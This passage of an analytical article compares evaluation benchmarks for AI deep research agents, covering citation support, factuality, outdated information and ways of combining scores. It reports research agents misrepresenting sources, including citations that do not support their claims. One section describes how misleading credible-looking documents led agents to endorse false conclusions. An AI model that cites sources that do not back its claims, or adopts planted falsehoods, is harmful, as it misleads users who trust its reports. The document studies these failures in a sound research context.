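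DEER then opens the cited pages and tests whether they support each claim. It calls the share of supported claims "claim factuality", but it doesn't test whether the claims are true, so Copilot's NATO claim would count as factual.

The checker also seems too strict. Two people checked 100 claims and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. On those 87, the checker agreed with them 77% of the time, while a program that always answered "supported" would have agreed 94% of the time. Because only 5 claims were unsupported, at least 15 of the checker's 20 errors must have been on supported claims that it rejected, so DEER probably understates how well citations support a report. The checker did better, at 88.5%, on a test set that included claims with altered numbers or reversed meanings.

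### Source quality and variety

DEER scores the sources themselves in several ways. It measures how many of them it can open, and how many are both reputable and support their claims. Academic journals and official statistics count as reputable, while personal blogs and forums don't. It also measures diversity, meaning how evenly the report spreads its citations. If $s_i$ is source $i$'s share of all citations and there are $N$ sources,

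$$\text{diversity}=10\left(1-\frac{\sum_i s_i^2-1/N}{1-1/N}\right)$$

If a report cites one source seven times and three others once each, the squared shares of its citations add up to 0.52, which gives a diversity score of 6.4 out of 10. A report that cites only two sources, five times each, scores a perfect 10. The formula measures how evenly citations are spread, and DEER counts the number of sources separately. Neither measure shows whether the sources are independent, so ten articles based on the same press release would count as ten sources.

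A claim with no source doesn't lower claim factuality, because DEER leaves type F out of that calculation. It does lower "evidence coverage", the share of all claims that are of types A to C. A harmless summary sentence lowers evidence coverage as much as an unsourced, invented fact does.

### Where agents did well and badly

GPT-5.2 grades five other dimensions of each report against 101 fixed criteria, using experts' notes on what each task requires. All scores in the table are out of 10. "Integrity" combines claim support with the quality and diversity of sources, and "sufficiency" measures how much evidence the report provides.

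| System | Meeting the request | Analysis | Structure | Format | Ethics | Integrity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 5.54 | 6.21 | 7.20 | 8.02 | 7.97 | 2.11 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 5.50 | 6.05 | 7.13 | 7.94 | 7.95 | 5.57 | 6.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.15 | 7.18 | 7.30 | 6.92 | 7.62 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.79 | 5.33 | 6.49 | 7.51 | 7.52 | 6.97 | 6.89 |
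| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 4.66 | 5.56 | 6.53 | 7.41 | 7.25 | 5.90 | 7.61 |

All the systems did well on format and ethics and much worse on analysis and meeting the request. The conference slides for *DEER* give more detailed scores, which appear to be for OpenAI's agent. One of the lowest is 3.8 for scope, which measures whether a report states its coverage, omissions and assumptions. This fits Wolfson's finding that agents rarely warn readers about gaps. The score for number of sources was 4.2, but a 4 already means 13 to 16 supporting sources, and full marks require 37.

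GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher without search than with it on all five dimensions of report quality. Han, Kim and colleagues suggest that outside material can blur a report's argument. Someone who saw only those five scores would have no reason to avoid the version without search, even though it scored 2.11 on integrity. GPT-5.2 also judged these dimensions, so it may have favoured its own reports.

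The quality scores seem to depend little on a report's length. Their correlation with word count was −0.02 across 800 reports. The sufficiency score probably depends more on length, since three of its four parts count claims, citations or sources.

### DREAM's searching evaluator

DEER checks claims only against the sources that a report cites. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator needs the same abilities as the agent it grades, including search. Before grading any reports, their evaluator does its own research on the question and writes a list of yes-or-no questions about facts a good answer should contain.

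For a request about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one item on the list checks whether the report gives the current deadline for selling the American business, 23 January 2026. The judge model in DeepResearch Bench, which can't search, wrote a criterion that requires the deadline but doesn't state the date, so an outdated report could pass.

To test whether a report's claims are true, DREAM picks the 30 most important ones and ignores their citations. It searches with neutral queries, such as "current inflation rate" for a claim that inflation has fallen to 2%, so that the results don't simply repeat the claim. It then looks separately for passages that support the claim and passages that contradict it. With $S$ claims supported, $P$ partly supported and $C$ contradicted, the score is

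$$\text{factuality}=\frac{S+0.5P}{S+P+C}$$

If 12 claims are supported, 4 partly supported, 4 contradicted and 10 impossible to verify, factuality is 14/20, or 0.70. The 10 unverifiable claims don't count, so an agent can invent an obscure detail without lowering its score if no web page mentions it.

### Outdated reports and planted errors

Ben Avraham and colleagues first tested whether evaluators notice outdated information. An agent wrote three reports on each of 20 fast-changing topics, one with current information and two with search results cut off at earlier dates. RACE is the report score from DeepResearch Bench, and all scores are out of 100.

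| Information up to | RACE, comprehensiveness | RACE, insight | DREAM, key facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| January 2025 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| January 2024 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 22.3 |

RACE's scores barely changed when reports were almost a year out of date. On a question about the current pope, its comprehensiveness score rose from 48.3 for the current report to 55.8 for the oldest, while DREAM's score fell from 64 to 0. The averages for the oldest reports include a report on Sudan's civil war that scored zero on every measure. Without it, RACE's comprehensiveness average would be 47.2. DREAM's score also wrongly rose for two topics when the information was a year older.

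The gain came from searching while writing DREAM's checklist, since the model that checks reports against it doesn't search. A person with an up-to-date checklist should therefore get a similar result, but would have to keep revising the checklist.

The second test used ten pairs of equally fluent reports, with flaws such as circular arguments and selectively chosen evidence planted in one report of each pair. RACE scored the flawed reports about 9% lower on average, but it scored several of them higher than the sound versions. DREAM's reasoning score, for which an agent looks up evidence and tests the report's arguments, was about 40% lower for the flawed reports.

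In the third test, Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced true claims with false ones that also had matching citations. They used 15 pairs of claims, on subjects such as how often to change engine oil. FACT's score stayed near 100% however many claims were false, because each cited page supported its claim. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

This shows clearly that support and truth are different measures, but it is weaker evidence that an evaluator needs to search. Several of the false claims are famous myths, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains, and a model without search would probably reject them if asked whether they were true. Also, not all the pairs are clean opposites. One compares two different quantities, the illegal share of Bitcoin transactions (46%) and the illegal share of total cryptocurrency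 volume (under 1%).

Ben Avraham and colleagues then graded three open-source research agents on tasks from three benchmarks. Citation integrity is high only if an agent cites most of its claims and the sources support them.

| Agent | Factuality | Citation integrity | Reputation of cited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 44.6 | 15.9 | 85.1 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 58.2 | 4.8 | 18.0 |
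| Tongyi Deep Research | 55.1 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

LangChain's agent had the best citation scores and the worst factuality. It cited sources for about 75% to 80% of its claims, but the cited pages seldom supported them. The other two agents rarely cited anything, which also explains their low scores for source reputation. Judging these agents by their number of citations or the reputation of their sources would therefore favor the least accurate one.

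### Can a misleading page fool the evaluator too?

An evaluator that searches the web can make the same mistakes as the agent it grades. If an outdated figure appears on dozens of sites, both may find and accept it, and the evaluator's agreement will look like confirmation. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval may bias DREAM's results.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) shows that credible-looking documents can lead research agents to endorse false conclusions. It gave such documents to two open-source agents and Gemini Deep Research, and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusions. The rate depended on how authoritative the source seemed and how the document was written, but the document's rank in the search results made little difference. Defences applied before and after the research reduced these endorsements but didn't eliminate them.

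The same experiment also partly answers the objection. Other models whose only task was to check the documents consistently identified them as misleading, but agents doing long research still adopted the false conclusions. An evaluator that examines one claim at a time and looks for evidence against it may therefore catch errors that the agent missed, though it still needs to find a page with the correct information.

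Ben Avraham and colleagues also ran the evaluator with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models ranked the agents in the same order on factuality. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking comes from one model's errors, but the three could still share an error by relying on the same web pages. Individual scores sometimes changed a lot. On DeepResearch Bench tasks, the reputation of Smolagents' sources scored 9 with Claude and 61 with DeepSeek.

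### DailyReport: faithful citations to unreliable pages

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, tested 17 systems on 150 requests based on trending topics and users' comments on social media. Gemini 3 Flash extracts each report's factual claims and verifies them with web searches, using the cited pages along with other sources. It produces three relevant scores:

- **Claim-reference consistency** measures whether the cited pages support the claims.
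- **Reference accuracy** measures whether the cited pages are themselves factually reliable.
- **Factuality** is the share of claims that the judge verified as correct, with less weight on parts of the request that the report only partly answered.

| System | Claim-reference consistency | Reference accuracy | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.858 | 0.550 | 0.616 |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 0.784 | 0.585 | 0.663 |
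| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 0.845 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 0.824 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 0.906 | 0.814 | 0.835 |

o3 Deep Research mostly represented its sources faithfully, but many of those sources were unreliable. A test of citation support alone would have placed it slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, although a much smaller share of its claims were correct. Its weakness was more in choosing sources than in reading them.

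o3 Deep Research dates from 2025, and the newer models did better on reference accuracy. Trending topics may also be harder to source well than established subjects, so the 0.550 shouldn't be applied to all of its reports. In manual spot checks, the judge's factuality verdicts were right 94.2% of the time, but the judge searches the web and faces the same objection as DREAM.

### LiveResearchBench: counting citation errors

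*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks that need current information, some of it up to the day of the test. Its citation association score measures whether factual claims have a source attached. o3 Deep Research scored only 30.9 out of 100 because it left many important claims uncited. DailyReport's consistency score wouldn't reveal this, since it covers only claims that have references.

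A separate judge with web access opens the links. It first checks that a link works, then that the page is on the right subject, and finally that it supports the claim. These are the average numbers of errors per report for three leading systems on two kinds of task:

| Task and system | Broken links | Irrelevant pages | Unsupported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad information search, GPT-5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
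| Broad information search, Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 | 47.0 |
| Broad information search, Open Deep Research | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 29.9 |
| Market analysis, GPT-5 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 65.0 |
| Market analysis, Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Market analysis, Open Deep Research | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 91.9 |

Most links worked well enough to look convincing, and the main problem was the pages' content. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar pattern in 14 models. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the models' factual accuracy was weaker.

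Open Deep Research, the LangChain agent that DREAM also tested, had the best citation association of the three (77.2) but the most errors on market analysis. Both benchmarks therefore found that it attaches many citations that don't support its claims.

The error counts are hard to compare between systems because they aren't rates, and a report with more citations has more chances for errors. The judge also counts every source that doesn't support its claim as an error, so a sentence with five citations adds four errors if only one of them supports the claim.

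### How journalists graded AI assistants

For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found a significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31% of answers, and about a fifth had major accuracy problems.

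Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals. The overall rate of 31% is therefore a poor estimate for any one of the four.

The journalists used a broader idea of good sourcing than most automated checks. The toolkit lists 14 ways sourcing can fail, including citing a page that doesn't support the claim, relying on outdated pages, using partisan sources inappropriately, and making false statements about where information came from. Some answers failed in the opposite way to Copilot's NATO claim. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, although the page it cited had the correct information.

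The assistants gave ordinary answers to news questions in mid-2025, so these results don't show how often deep research reports fail. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. But the study supports the automated benchmarks' finding that the presence of a source is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The EBU (2025) describes the study as a second round, after one the BBC published in February 2025. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the rounds. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television still reported the October 2025 figures in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and no third round seems to have appeared.

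## AstaBench and DR Tulu 2: combining unlike scores in one suite

A developer who runs an agent on several benchmarks gets different kinds of scores, such as nDCG for a ranked list, accuracy for short answers and a judge model's grade for a report. Many developers average them because a single number is easier to compare, but the average depends partly on things unrelated to the agents, such as how many benchmarks of each kind the suite contains and how widely their scores vary.

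Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, tested 57 agents on scientific research tasks. Their suite, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks covering literature, code, data analysis and complete research projects. For literature tasks, it provides a search tool that hides papers published after a set date, so agents that use it search the same papers whenever they are tested. Commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research use their own search, which may explain some of the difference in their scores.

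### Three kinds of literature task

PaperFindingBench asks for a ranked list of papers. Of its 333 queries, 48 look for one known paper ("the alpha-geometry paper") and 43 define a set by facts such as venue and citations ("acl 2024 papers that cite the transformers paper"). The correct papers for these are known, so the score is F1. The other 242 queries describe what a paper should contain, and no complete list of correct papers exists. Bragg and colleagues estimate recall for these from partial labels and a judge model's verdicts. They then combine the estimated recall $\hat R$ with the nDCG $N$ of the list:

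$$S=\frac{2\hat R N}{\hat R+N}$$

An agent with an estimated recall of 0.30 and an nDCG of 0.90 scores 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.60. Good ordering therefore can't make up for missing most of the papers. The benchmark's final score averages all the queries, so it already mixes two formulas.

LitQA2 consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, each with a target paper whose full text can answer it. AstaBench tests agents on 75 of them and computes two scores:

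$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{questions answered correctly}}{\text{all questions}},\qquad \text{recall@30}=\frac{\text{questions with the target paper in the top 30}}{\text{all questions}}$$

ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 test questions in computer science, such as how researchers usually evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. The agent writes a long answer with citations, and a judge model scores the coverage $C$ and precision $P$ of both the answer and its citations:

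$$S=\frac{C_{\text{answer}}+P_{\text{answer}}+C_{\text{citations}}+P_{\text{citations}}}{4}$$

A report with 0.95 on both answer scores and 0.65 on both citation scores gets 0.80 overall, the same as a report with 0.80 on all four. This matters for the published ranking because the three highest-scoring tools (Ai2's Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review) owe their lead to the citation scores.

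### Do the same agents lead?

Eighteen agents attempted the whole suite. Most use ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, or Smolagents Coder, in which the model acts by writing code. Asta v0 coordinates several of Ai2's specialised agents. These are six of the 18, with all scores out of 100:

| Agent | PaperFindingBench | LitQA2, paper found | LitQA2, answer correct | ScholarQA-CS2 |
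|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta v0 | 37.6 | 90.7 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 26.4 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 79.8 |
| ReAct, GPT-5-mini | 22.0 | 56.0 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 68.0 | 78.3 |
| ReAct, o3 | 19.3 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 12.9 | 66.7 | 22.7 | 53.3 |

Asta v0 was the best of the 18 at finding papers and writing reports, but only sixth at answering LitQA2 questions. ReAct with GPT-5 got nine more of the 75 questions right, a difference that could be due to chance.

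Across all 18 agents, the rank correlation was 0.75 between PaperFindingBench and LitQA2 accuracy, 0.70 between PaperFindingBench and ScholarQA-CS2, and 0.55 between LitQA2 accuracy and ScholarQA-CS2. The short-answer and long-report rankings therefore agreed least, even though the group includes some agents that did badly on nearly everything.

ReAct with GPT-5-mini changed rank the most, coming fourth on both PaperFindingBench and LitQA2 accuracy but 17th on reports. Its report score has an unusually wide margin of error, ±7.4 points, which is roughly what you would expect if a third of its reports scored around 80 and the rest scored zero. The agent may therefore often have failed to produce a usable report, rather than written poor ones.

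Scores for finding the right paper and for answering the question also diverged on LitQA2. ReAct with GPT-4o found the target paper for two-thirds of the questions but answered fewer than a quarter correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4, ReAct found the paper for fewer than half but answered 68% correctly. Memory or guessing could explain the extra correct answers.

Ai2 built both the suite and the leading agent, which could bias PaperFindingBench for or against Ai2's own Paper Finder. Bragg and colleagues started with queries on which Paper Finder did badly, but gave priority to those where removing one of its components made the results worse. That priority favours the complete Paper Finder over simpler agents. The published scores date from 2025, when GPT-5 was one of the newest models, so current agents probably do better.

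### How AstaBench combines scores and costs

AstaBench's literature score includes a fifth benchmark score, for building tables that compare papers. The two LitQA2 scores get half weight so that the same questions don't count twice:

$$\text{Literature}=\frac{\text{PaperFinding}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{LitQA2}_{\text{found}}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{LitQA2}_{\text{correct}}+\text{ScholarQA}+\text{Tables}}{4}$$

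For ReAct with GPT-5, this gives 54.6. The overall score is the plain average of the four categories. Data analysis has only one benchmark, so that benchmark makes up a quarter of the overall score, while PaperFindingBench makes up a sixteenth. A ten-point gain on the data analysis benchmark raises the overall score by 2.5 points, but the same gain on PaperFindingBench raises it by 0.6.

Bragg and colleagues also report the cost per problem. Their software records how many tokens the model used and applies a frozen list of prices, so a later price cut doesn't make newer agents look more efficient. The calculation includes discounts for reusing cached text but not for slower or batched processing. The figures are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting what a user would be charged.

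An agent can be expensive to run even if its model has a low price per token. On PaperFindingBench, ReAct with Llama 4 Scout, one such model, cost $2.82 per query and scored 5.4, while Asta Paper Finder cost $0.06 and scored 39.7. Bragg and colleagues explain that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops.

Averages can also mislead about cost. Asta v0 costs $3.40 per problem overall, while ReAct with GPT-5 costs about $0.31. But most of Asta v0's cost comes from complete research projects, at $12.57 each. On literature tasks, it costs $0.58, compared with $0.30 for ReAct with GPT-5. Someone who only wants a literature search would be wrong to reject Asta v0 because of its overall cost.

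### DR Tulu 2 and its ten benchmarks

Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, an open deep research agent with only four billion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026) gives its scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Short answers from the live web | 44.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, BM25 | Short answers from a fixed corpus | 53.1 |
| FinSearchComp | Financial questions | 57.8 |
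| FrontierScience-Research | Research problems in science | 39.0 |
| SEAL-0 | Questions with conflicting search results | 46.8 |
| GAIA | Multi-step questions for assistants | 78.7 |
| DeepSearchQA | Single answers and complete lists | 57.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 31.7 |
| HSCodeComp | Customs codes for products | 41.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Long reports, graded against a checklist | 41.3 |
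| Average | | 49.3 |

Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* labels this figure "average accuracy" in its chart, although the figure includes the share of checklist criteria that reports met. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, which share questions, together make up a fifth of the average, twice as much as long reports.

Benchmarks where agents' scores vary widely also influence the ranking more. On BrowseComp, DR Tulu 2 is 47 points behind GPT-6 Astra, but on DeepResearch Bench II it is only 10 points behind the best agent in Meituan's tests. A small agent could write the best reports and still have a low average because it does poorly on BrowseComp.

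DR Tulu 2 averages 9.7 points more than Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open agent, and 0.9 points less than Qwen3.5-397B, a model nearly a hundred times its size. GPT-5 averages 52.0 and GPT-6.1 Sol 67.9. DR Tulu 2 and Qwen3.5-397B could still differ widely on individual tasks, because the 0.9-point gap could come from a nine-point difference on a single benchmark or from large leads for each model that mostly cancel out.

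Ai2 also reports that DR Tulu 2 beat the other open research agents on nine of the ten benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than its lead on the average, because a count of wins doesn't depend on how widely each benchmark's scores vary. But a win counts the same whether the lead is half a point or twenty points.

Ai2 plots the average against the cost of running the model on each question. It prices a specially trained agent as if it were the base model, and leaves out the cost of the separate model that some open agents use to summarise pages. Tongyi's average of 39.6 comes from a version with a summariser, so it shouldn't be paired with the cost on the chart.

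### Training on a local document collection

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained the agent without live search. Their software starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. A research agent explores the collection from each seed and writes a question with a way to check the answer. The software then predicts the queries an agent might send while answering the question, downloads the matching web pages once, and adds them to the collection.

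Chen and colleagues examined whether agents lose anything by practising on a local collection. They compared the two kinds of training by testing the resulting agents on the live web, and averaged the scores over general web search, finance and science.

| Training | Accuracy on the live web | Search fees | Waiting for searches, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
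| Local collection | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

This is good evidence that local training, which is much cheaper, can work at least as well as live training, but the 2.8-point lead is too small to show that it is better. DR Tulu 2's higher average over ten benchmarks is weaker evidence, because the agent also trained with more text in its context and more tool calls than earlier open agents.

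The result may not hold for every local collection. Chen and colleagues' collection contained pages an agent would probably look for, and agents trained on it did better than agents trained on the same questions with a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia. Training with a weaker retriever made agents search more persistently and answer more accurately on the live web than training with a stronger one.

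Both groups of agents took the final test on the live web, so the comparison shows only that skills learned locally carry over to it. It doesn't show that a test on a fixed corpus predicts a score on the live web.

### Searching files without a retriever

An agent can also search a collection without a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave agents the raw files and ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which returns every line that contains a given piece of text. In one example, the agent searches for lines that contain both "Spider-Man" and "title", notices a document called "Spider-Man in film", and then searches for that phrase to read about the film's screenwriters.

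Grep doesn't rank its results by relevance, so the model has to produce the ranked list. The agent searches, reads the promising passages, and finally lists documents from most to least relevant. A program scores that list with nDCG@10, just as it would score a retriever's output. PaperFindingBench also scores a list that the agent returns as its answer.

nDCG therefore means something different for an agent than for a retriever. BM25's score measures how well a formula orders documents for one query, usually within a fraction of a second, while the agent's score measures the model's judgement after up to 300 rounds of searching and reading.

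Li and colleagues report accuracy and nDCG separately:

| System | BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy | Six question sets, average accuracy | Six ranking sets, average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 83.0% | 68.5 |
| File search, GPT-5.4 nano | 62.9% | 68.0% | 56.7 |
| Dense retriever, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | – | – |
| Best system without file search | 71.7% | 52.3% | 47.0 |

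The fairest comparison is between the two BrowseComp-Plus runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. File search raised accuracy by 11 points and cut the cost from $1,440 to $1,016. Some of that gain may come from reading whole documents, since the benchmark's standard search tool shows only their openings. In the other two columns, the best competing systems used models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the gaps also reflect a stronger model.

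One unusual result also affects the average for the ranking tasks. File search with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads ReasonRank-32B, the best competing system, by an average of 21.5 points across six sets. About 44% of that lead comes from ArguAna, where ReasonRank scored only 28.7, below BM25. On SciFact, the lead was just 0.2 points.

As with BRIGHT-Pro, a score for finding documents can rank systems differently from a score for answers. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with GPT-5.4 nano, an agent with the dense retriever found 56.7% of the gold documents and answered 45% of the questions correctly. An agent with file search found only 28.0% of the gold documents but answered 73% of the questions correctly. The two were about equally likely to find at least one gold document (74% and 70%, respectively), but the file search agent was better at locating the useful passage inside it.

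File search works much worse on larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to about 200,000 documents, the number of tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. Scores on small collections are therefore little evidence of how well file search would work on one the size of the scientific literature.

### When rescaling changes the winner

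Suppose agent A scores 0.80 on short answers and 0.46 on reports, while agent B scores 0.70 and 0.52. A has the higher plain average, 0.63 to 0.61. But if report scores usually fall between 0.40 and 0.55, as RACE scores do, B's lead of 0.06 on reports covers a large part of that range. Rescaling makes the usual minimum 0 and the usual maximum 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-\text{minimum}}{\text{maximum}-\text{minimum}}$$

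| | Short answers | Reports | Reports, rescaled | Plain average | Average with rescaled reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

B now leads clearly, although neither agent has changed. In fact, B leads whenever the range used for report scores is narrower than 0.60.

Rescaling makes scores more comparable, but the choice of ranges can change the ranking. If short answers usually score between 0.65 and 0.85, and we rescale those too, A's answer score becomes 0.75 and B's becomes 0.25. A then leads again, by 0.575 to 0.525. If the ranges come from the scores of the agents in the test, adding one very weak agent can change the order of the others.

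On AstaBench's literature tasks, ReAct with GPT-4.1 averages 46.4 and Smolagents Coder with GPT-5 averages 46.0. Rescaling each part by the range of the 18 agents' scores on it puts Smolagents ahead, 0.64 to 0.62. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the two agents are best treated as tied.

Averaging reduces noise. ReAct with GPT-5 has a margin of error of ±8.6 points on each LitQA2 score but only ±2.2 on the literature average. This added precision helps when the parts measure similar abilities, but when they measure different ones, the average may not be what a user needs to know.

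Separate scores let users apply their own priorities. Those who want reports can choose B and those who want quick facts can choose A, without deciding how to weigh one task against the other. An agent that leads on every part also leads on any weighted average. If the order differs between parts, a suite with a single ranking should publish its weights and ranges next to the separate scores, so readers can check whether different choices would change the winner.
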